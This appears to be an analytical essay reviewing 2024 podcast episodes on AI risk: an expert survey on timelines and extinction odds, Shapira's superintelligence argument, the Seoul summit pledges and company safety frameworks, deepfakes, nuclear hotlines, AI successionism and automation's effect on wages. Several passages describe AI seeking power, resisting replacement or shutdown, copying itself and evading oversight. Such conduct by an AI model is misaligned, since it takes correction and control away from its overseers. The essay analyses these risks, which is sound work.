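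The dates depend heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their answers put the even chance in 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should be close. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made people think of harder cases, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Answers also depended on whether the question specified the probability or the number of years. People who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away on average. For people who gave the chance for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, the 50 per cent point came out at 34 years.

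Readers can therefore use this survey to support almost any decade from the 2040s to the 2110s. The change in forecasts since 2022 is better evidence than the dates themselves, because the questions stayed the same. Even the later of the two answers, 34 years, was sooner than the previous year's combined forecast.

Respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent, and a mean of 9 per cent, to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Thirty-eight per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, and the share answering 10 per cent or more ranged from 41 to 51 per cent. The share was highest for the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment because people fail to control AI. It was 47 per cent for a broader question about AI causing the same disaster in any way. A disaster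 can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes together, so these answers are rough expressions of worry more than calculated probabilities. They still show that the worry was common in the field and not limited to a few campaigners.

Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which other groups gave lower numbers. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events.

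The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35 per cent chose slower, 27 per cent the current speed and 39 per cent faster. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower", the nearest option to a pause. They agreed far more on safety research. Seventy per cent wanted society to give it higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Most also thought that getting AI to do what people want, and not just what they literally ask for, was an important problem and harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other AI problems.

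Because 85 per cent of those contacted didn't respond, their answers could have changed these results a good deal. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to put a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome (19 per cent of them against 38), the true share would be 0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 19, or about 22 per cent. Grace and colleagues looked for such a gap and found few signs of one. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample wasn't full of activists. It did underrepresent industry, since researchers at companies were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They may have known more about unreleased models, but their median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5 per cent.

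### How the forecasts have held up

Some of the near-term forecasts were about right or slightly too slow. The respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model by itself, and coding agents could do both by 2026.

Their forecasts for mathematics were much more cautious. One milestone was solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. The respondents expected the chance of this to reach 50% after 2047, later than their date for machines that can do everything better than people. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because doing everything better than people includes proving theorems.

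Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of later forecasts of AI progress and found that most were too slow. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had been too optimistic, though slightly. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

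Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for that year with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent, but on a cybersecurity test the forecast was 20 points too low. So the models passed Todd's figure for 2026 a year early.

All this is a good reason to think 2047 was too late. It is much weaker evidence about the extinction estimates, since AI can arrive sooner than expected without being more dangerous than expected. It does make the researchers' 5 per cent harder to dismiss by citing the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, because the superforecasters have the worse record on AI.

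### Arms races and sudden jumps

Docker and Grace discussed AI arms races for two and a half minutes and discontinuous progress for about four. The Future of Life Institute's notes list the topics but not Grace's answers, though she had written about both.

In her 2023 essay *AI is Not an Arms Race*, Katja Grace argued that in a real arms race, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but in a race to build dangerous AI, the winner may be destroyed along with everyone else. She compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may break the ice and drown everyone.

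An example with invented numbers shows when she is right. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country, arriving together and carefully is worth 0.5 to each, and a disaster is worth −10 to each. If the rival waits, racing is the better choice only when (1 − *p*) − 10*p* is more than 0.5, where *p* is the chance that racing ends in disaster. This means *p* must be below about 4.5 per cent. But if the rival is racing anyway, waiting no longer prevents the disaster, and a country has good reason to join in unless that would make disaster a lot more likely. Her argument works best where countries can check on each other, and a government that expects to be cheated will find little reassurance in it.

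Discontinuous progress means a jump far ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts measures such jumps by how many years of progress at the previous rate they equal. If a technology had been improving by 1 per cent a year and then improved by 50 per cent at once, the jump would be roughly 40 years. In a 2021 investigation, Grace and others found ten jumps of more than a century in the history of technology. The first nuclear weapons were one, measured by explosive power per kilogram. Large jumps are rare, but it is hard to say how rare because the count depends on which technologies and measures the researchers chose to look at. The question matters for AI policy because gradual progress would give people weaker systems to learn from before dangerous ones arrive.

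### Shapira's argument about superintelligence

Liron Shapira, whose episode came out on 19 April, thinks dangerous AI systems could well wipe out humanity. The Future of Life Institute's notes on the interview outline his argument in order, and he has explained the steps in more detail elsewhere.

He starts by defining intelligence as optimisation power, the ability to steer the world towards otherwise unlikely outcomes. Much of this argument comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measured optimisation power in bits. If only one in 1,024 possible outcomes is as good for an agent as the one it achieves, the agent has supplied 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. On this definition, a superintelligence will tend to get what it wants. People also need money, allies and time to get things done, and the cleverest are seldom in charge, but an AI that can run thousands of copies of itself and earn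 money online would be short of fewer of those things.

Shapira's next step is "goal-completeness", a term he explained in a December 2023 essay by comparison with computers. Engineers once built a separate machine for each calculation, until general-purpose computers replaced most of them because one machine could run any program. Likewise, a goal-complete AI could pursue any goal someone gave it, while a chess program can pursue only one. Shapira expects such AI to prevail commercially for the same reasons. If he is right, an AI's intelligence does not guarantee that its goal is good.

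This step is open to two objections. First, today's language models learn habits and values from human writing along with their abilities, rather than having a goal inserted separately, so their values and abilities may not be as separable as a program and a computer. Second, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Shapira, in *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, that a superintelligence could well converge on compassionate values even if it started out nasty. This offers little reassurance, because Goertzel added that he had tried to convince himself of it and hadn't quite managed to.

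An AI could also develop dangerous subgoals, because money, access and allies usually help with any goal, and it can't pursue any goal once someone has switched it off. One of Shapira's examples of power-seeking in *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me* is a business assistant. An assistant that had to raise profits over several years would have some reason to seek wider access to the company's accounts and to resist a manager who wanted to replace it. Most tasks are small, and an AI booking a flight gains nothing by taking over the airline. Developers can also train models to accept being shut down. These reasons for reassurance get weaker as companies hand over longer and more open-ended jobs. The researchers in Grace's survey were unsure whether AI would seek power. Of eleven traits that some advanced AI might have by 2043, taking action to gain power was the only one whose median rating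 was below an even chance.

Shapira then turns to "foom", very rapid self-improvement. Suppose an AI doubles its ability in twelve months, and being twice as able lets it make the next doubling in half the time. The doublings take 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never adds up to more than 24, so ability grows without limit within two years. But if each doubling is also twice as hard as the last, every one takes twelve months and there is no explosion. Critics of foom think the second case is closer to the truth, because research also needs experiments and chips, which an AI can't produce by thinking alone.

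Rejecting foom answers only a small part of Shapira's case for doom. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), he put the chance of doom at 50 per cent and the chance of foom at 10 per cent. Even if every foom ended in doom, the other 40 percentage points would have to come from slower routes.

He and Docker also discussed an Apollo programme for AI safety for about eight minutes. The notes give no details, but the comparison suggests a huge government effort with a single aim. The original Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Its engineers also knew the physics they needed and could learn from failure. After a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, NASA redesigned the capsule and reached the Moon two years later. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to align a superintelligence, and if a failure there is final, no amount of funding would allow a second attempt.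 Such a programme might still be worthwhile for research on weaker systems.

### Jacobsen's timeline

Annie Jacobsen's episode of 5 April was about nuclear war, a disaster that could already happen. In her book, North Korea fires a missile at Washington without warning or explanation. American satellites detect it within seconds, and the president has about six minutes to choose a response. The interceptors miss. A second missile, from a North Korean submarine, hits a nuclear power station in California, and the first destroys Washington about 33 minutes after launch. The American missiles fired in reply have to cross Russia to reach North Korea. Russia's leaders mistake them for an attack on their own country and fire about a thousand warheads at the United States, which fires back. The war lasts 72 minutes, and the cold and famine that follow kill billions. Jacobsen's scenario needs several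 unlikely things to go wrong in a row, beginning with a North Korean attack that has no motive, so it is weak evidence of how probable a nuclear war is, but much better evidence of how little time leaders would have to stop one.

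## May and June 2024: the Seoul summit, deepfakes, war and work

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't reduce far enough. The summit was the second in a series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The podcast had devoted an episode to Bletchley, an interview with FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, on 17 November 2023. It did not do the same for Seoul, though FLI took part in the summit and its president, Max Tegmark, said a good deal there.

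### What governments and companies agreed

Leaders met by video on the first day. Ten countries and the EU joined the non-binding declaration, which the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) reproduces in full. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and supported cooperation between national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

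The ministers' statement of 22 May was more specific. Its signatories agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists or other non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They also committed to developing shared thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) reports only 19 countries at the session, so some governments probably signed without sending anyone. Chinese officials attended in person but signed neither document, although a Chinese company, Zhipu, joined the companies' pledge.

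The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the eight commitments in that pledge. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The company would name thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models were to them. It would continue with a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

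Holly Elmore had complained in February that Anthropic's similar policy was only a voluntary promise, and the Seoul pledge is open to the same complaint. Companies set their own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and decide for themselves whether a model has reached them. A company could therefore keep every commitment by setting a threshold that none of its models will reach. It may also change its approach later if it explains why in public. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

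FLI's main request before the summit was modest. Bello (2024), in *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, recommended that governments appoint someone to coordinate the safety institutes' joint work. Tegmark was much blunter in an interview at the summit, which The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024) reported on 25 May. He accused the industry of deliberately drawing attention away from existential risk, which could delay strict regulation until it was too late. He compared the moment to the 1940s, when physicists realised that a nuclear bomb was close. The charge of distraction fits the leaders' declaration better than the ministers' statement, which did name loss of human oversight as a severe risk.

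### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May, four days before the summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that the company first identifies how a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in it, which it calls a critical capability level. The first levels covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. One autonomy level describes a model that can acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers.

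The company would run "early warning" tests that a model should fail well before it reached a critical level. It planned to repeat them each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take a little over nine months. The plan is safe only if no model goes from failing a warning test to reaching the critical level within one interval between tests. A sudden jump in ability of the kind Katja Grace has studied could break that assumption.

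A model that triggered the warning would get stronger security against theft and tighter limits on its use. Dragan and colleagues wanted these decisions to weigh benefits against risks, and called the framework exploratory. The forum post's title is harsh on a first attempt, but outsiders would find it hard to enforce a framework made up of aims and trade-offs.

Google DeepMind has since filled some of the gaps. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added a level for harmful manipulation and plans for models that might interfere with people's attempts to change them or shut them down. It also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Such a model could do its most consequential work before any customer had access to it. In April 2026 the company added lower levels to catch less extreme risks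 sooner.

### What became of the promises

Companies have mostly kept the easiest promise, which was to publish a safety framework. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. The March 2025 edition also linked to documents from Amazon, IBM, Samsung and Nvidia, and to a draft from xAI. By then, Nvidia and three other companies had joined the original sixteen. The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

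The frameworks themselves were weak. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them between 8 and 35 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. In July 2025 FLI graded seven companies and gave none better than a D for its planning against existential risk. FLI campaigns for stricter rules, so it isn't neutral, but Stelling's team reached a similarly poor verdict by a different method.

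It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. The best-known accusation concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety report. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI calling this a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments require transparency but set no deadline, so the critics had a stronger case on the spirit of the text than on its wording.

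The promise to stop has weakened more. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, and Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. Both companies announced the changes, as the Seoul commitments allow. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage, usually because a rival is carrying on.

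Legislators have now made part of the pledge compulsory. A California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and the EU's code of practice also calls for one. Neither requires all companies to use the same threshold.

Governments didn't produce the shared thresholds they had promised either. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) describes how policymakers there moved away from existential risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement. India followed with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where development and access to AI were among the main subjects. The series has survived and grown, but it no longer serves the purpose set at Bletchley, with the regular scientific report as the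 main exception.

### Deepfakes and who should be liable

The Seoul companies also affirmed that they would help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. Labels work against a forged speech by a politician, but they do very little for a woman whose face someone has put on a naked body, because the image humiliates her even when every viewer knows it is fake.

Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, discussed such cases in the episode of 24 May. Tegmark interviewed her himself, and the Future of Life Institute (2024) called it a special episode in its newsletter. The notes list chapters on women, on protecting ordinary victims and on bodily autonomy as a right. They don't include her arguments, but figures from the period show why the episode focused on women. Deeptrace, a Dutch security company, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019. Ninety-six per cent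 were pornography made without consent, and everyone shown on the leading websites for it was a woman.

Famous women such as Taylor Swift get most of the press coverage, but Ksenia Bakina cautioned in a discussion published by the Open University (2025) that women outside public life are affected too. In October 2023, girls at a high school in New Jersey learned that boys had made fake nude pictures of them. A fifteen-year-old has to go back to class with the people who saw the pictures, without a celebrity's lawyers or large, supportive audience.

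The law could hold several people responsible for one such picture. A developer trains an image model, someone else uses it to build an app that removes clothes from photographs, a user makes the picture, and a website spreads it. Punishing the user is the least controversial option, since he intended the harm, but he is often anonymous, abroad or a child. Websites are easier to find, though they usually act only after people have seen the picture. The makers of a "nudify" app have no good excuse, because their product has hardly any other use. Liability for the developer is the hardest case. A general image model has many legitimate uses, and nobody can recall it once the developer has released the weights for anyone to download. But only the developer can remove pornography from the data before training the model.

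FLI's Ban Deepfakes campaign called for a ban at every stage of production and distribution. Tegmark had argued for a very broad prohibition in a January interview that FLI titled *Why Nearly All Deepfakes Should Be Illegal* (2024). "Nearly all" goes too far if it includes satire, film-making and pictures that their subjects agreed to. The Open University speakers drew the line at consent, which is a better standard. But the campaign was right to target every stage, because a law aimed only at users leaves the tools on sale.

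Laws passed since then have gradually extended from publishing intimate deepfakes to making them, and then to the AI systems that produce them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In England and Wales, making such an image, or asking someone else to make it, became an offence in February 2026, even if nobody shares it. A month earlier, users of the social network X had used xAI's chatbot Grok to digitally undress real women in photographs on a huge scale. The EU's new ban under the AI Act, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to the AI systems themselves. It comes closest to what FLI wanted, though regulators have not had time to show whether they can enforce it against an app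 with no office in Europe.

### Ruhl on hotlines

Christian Ruhl's episode of 7 June was about the danger of war between the United States and China. He and Docker spent twelve minutes on the security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival sees this as preparation to attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. The longest chapter of the interview, at twenty-two minutes, was about hotlines.

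A hotline is a direct line between governments or armed forces for use in a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled. Washington and Beijing have several, but the Chinese side often doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Better equipment can't solve this, because many Chinese officials think that a reliable hotline would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China. American officials want the line because they expect to keep operating there. Both positions are reasonable on their own terms, which makes the problem an example of the security dilemma.

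Unofficial diplomacy is one way round such a deadlock. Retired officials and scholars can try out proposals that a serving diplomat couldn't mention without seeming to concede something, and then brief their governments. But they can't make commitments on anyone's behalf, and in a country as centralised as China it may be unclear whether they are passing on what they hear. Official contact produced one small result after the episode, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

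The notes also list eight minutes on preventing escalation after a war has begun. Ruhl explained his interest in this in a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, where he called such measures "the seatbelts and airbags of the nuclear world". The interview covered how governments could negotiate an end to a nuclear war that had destroyed their usual means of communication. Leaders who expect to be able to limit a war may be readier to start one, but that effect would have to be strong to outweigh the benefit of these measures, because in Annie Jacobsen's scenario nobody manages to stop the war and billions of people die.

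### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, whose episode came out on 3 May, does not share the assumption in the Seoul documents that people want AI to serve them. He and Docker spent sixteen minutes on whether humanity should eventually create AGI and fifteen on what would make it a "worthy successor". The notes don't include his answers, but he has devoted a long series to the idea on his own podcast, *The Trajectory*.

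Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In his writing, he says it must be conscious, so that its existence has value for itself, and must keep expanding what it can do and experience. He thinks a race between companies could easily produce an AI that felt nothing and destroyed everything of value, so he favours international coordination. On coordination, he and the advocates of a pause want much the same thing for some years.

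They disagree about the end goal. At a symposium Faggella held in New York in September 2025, the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could remain "just a tool for us". According to Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Most people outside that room would consider a future without their children a loss, however impressive the beings living in it.

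Faggella answers that humans replaced earlier species, few people regret it, and it would be odd if moral value had reached its peak with us. This is a fairly persuasive argument that minds better than ours are possible, but it doesn't follow that anyone may replace the people alive now. A parent can hope that her children will surpass her without agreeing to die when they do. The plan also depends on knowing that an AI is conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for that. If people gave up their future to a system that only behaved as if it had experiences, they would gain nothing of moral value by Faggella's own standard.

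*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for views like Faggella's. It argues that people who build or welcome a technology that might end humanity can ease the conflict they feel by thinking less of humanity. The essay quotes Faggella's remark that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. This explanation may well describe some of his audience, but it doesn't show that his argument is wrong, since people can believe something for a comforting reason and still be right.

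### Korinek on wages

Anton Korinek's episode of 21 June was about an outcome in which people stay in charge and machines do their jobs. The chapter list closely follows a paper he published in March, so the mechanism described below comes from the paper, and he may have explained it differently to Docker.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes almost no computing power, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, even though people do it without thinking. This mismatch is known as Moravec's paradox. As computing gets cheaper, machines can do every task up to a rising level of complexity, and only people can do the rest.

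Economists usually answer fears about automation by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. New technology has always created new jobs. Korinek and Suh accept this, but argue that new jobs recombine old tasks, so once machines can do those tasks, they can do the new jobs too. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what she wants, writes it down, reads the result and judges it, all of which people did before chatbots existed.

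Automation first raises wages and then lowers them. The economy needs all the tasks, so when machines take over some of them, workers can concentrate on the rest, where they are scarce and valuable. But the rest keeps shrinking, and eventually too many workers crowd into too few tasks. The paper's equations illustrate this for an economy with four units of machinery for each unit of labour, where tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5). If the wage is 1 before any automation, it rises to 2.56 when machines can do half the tasks, then falls to 1.99 at 70 per cent and 1 at 80 per cent. By then output has risen from 1 to 5, and all the gains have gone to the owners of the machines, even though a fifth of the tasks still need workers.

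That example holds the number of machines fixed. In reality people invest in more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines will be able to do all of them by a definite date. From then on, a worker's labor is worth no more than that of the machine that can replace her, however much people save. Korinek and Suh think a maximum is plausible because the brain's computing power is finite.

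If there is no maximum, wages may rise forever, but only if automation is slow enough. With the paper's illustrative numbers, wages keep growing as long as machines take over no more than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9 per cent. Above 18 per cent they collapse, even though some work always remains for people.

The paper simulates four cases:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
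|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, with no end | Grow by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

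With the paper's starting values, a collapse means a fall of almost two-thirds, while the economy ends up growing by 18 per cent a year. These numbers depend on assumptions nobody can check, and Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) sensibly concludes that policy has to be adaptable. The fourth scenario is the most awkward for a government, because for several years it would look the same as the third. A country that rebuilt its welfare system for a permanent end of work might find that the slump was only temporary, but waiting to find out would leave millions of people without an adequate income for most of a decade.

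Some of the paper's extensions make things worse for workers. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, workers eventually lose their advantage even when the supply of human tasks is endless. With a tenth of income going to minerals, wages peak after about 10 years in the otherwise comfortable first scenario. Automating research, by contrast, raises wages along with everything else. Under strong simplifying assumptions, it produces the economic version of an intelligence explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Real output can't become infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

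People could also reserve certain jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Docker and Korinek discussed the idea for over five minutes. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising, but there probably would not be enough. Few customers insisted on a human bank teller once the machine was cheaper, though they may insist on a human priest.

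The conversation then turned to universal basic income for twelve minutes. The model contains only one household, which owns all the machines and therefore gets richer as its wages fall. Most real households own little besides their ability to work, so the same collapse in wages would ruin them unless governments taxed the machines' owners and shared out the proceeds. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could also bring workers large gains but would sacrifice a growing share of output. This is a reason to go slowly even if Elmore and Yampolskiy are wrong about control, though a government able to redistribute the extra output could make workers better off without the delay.
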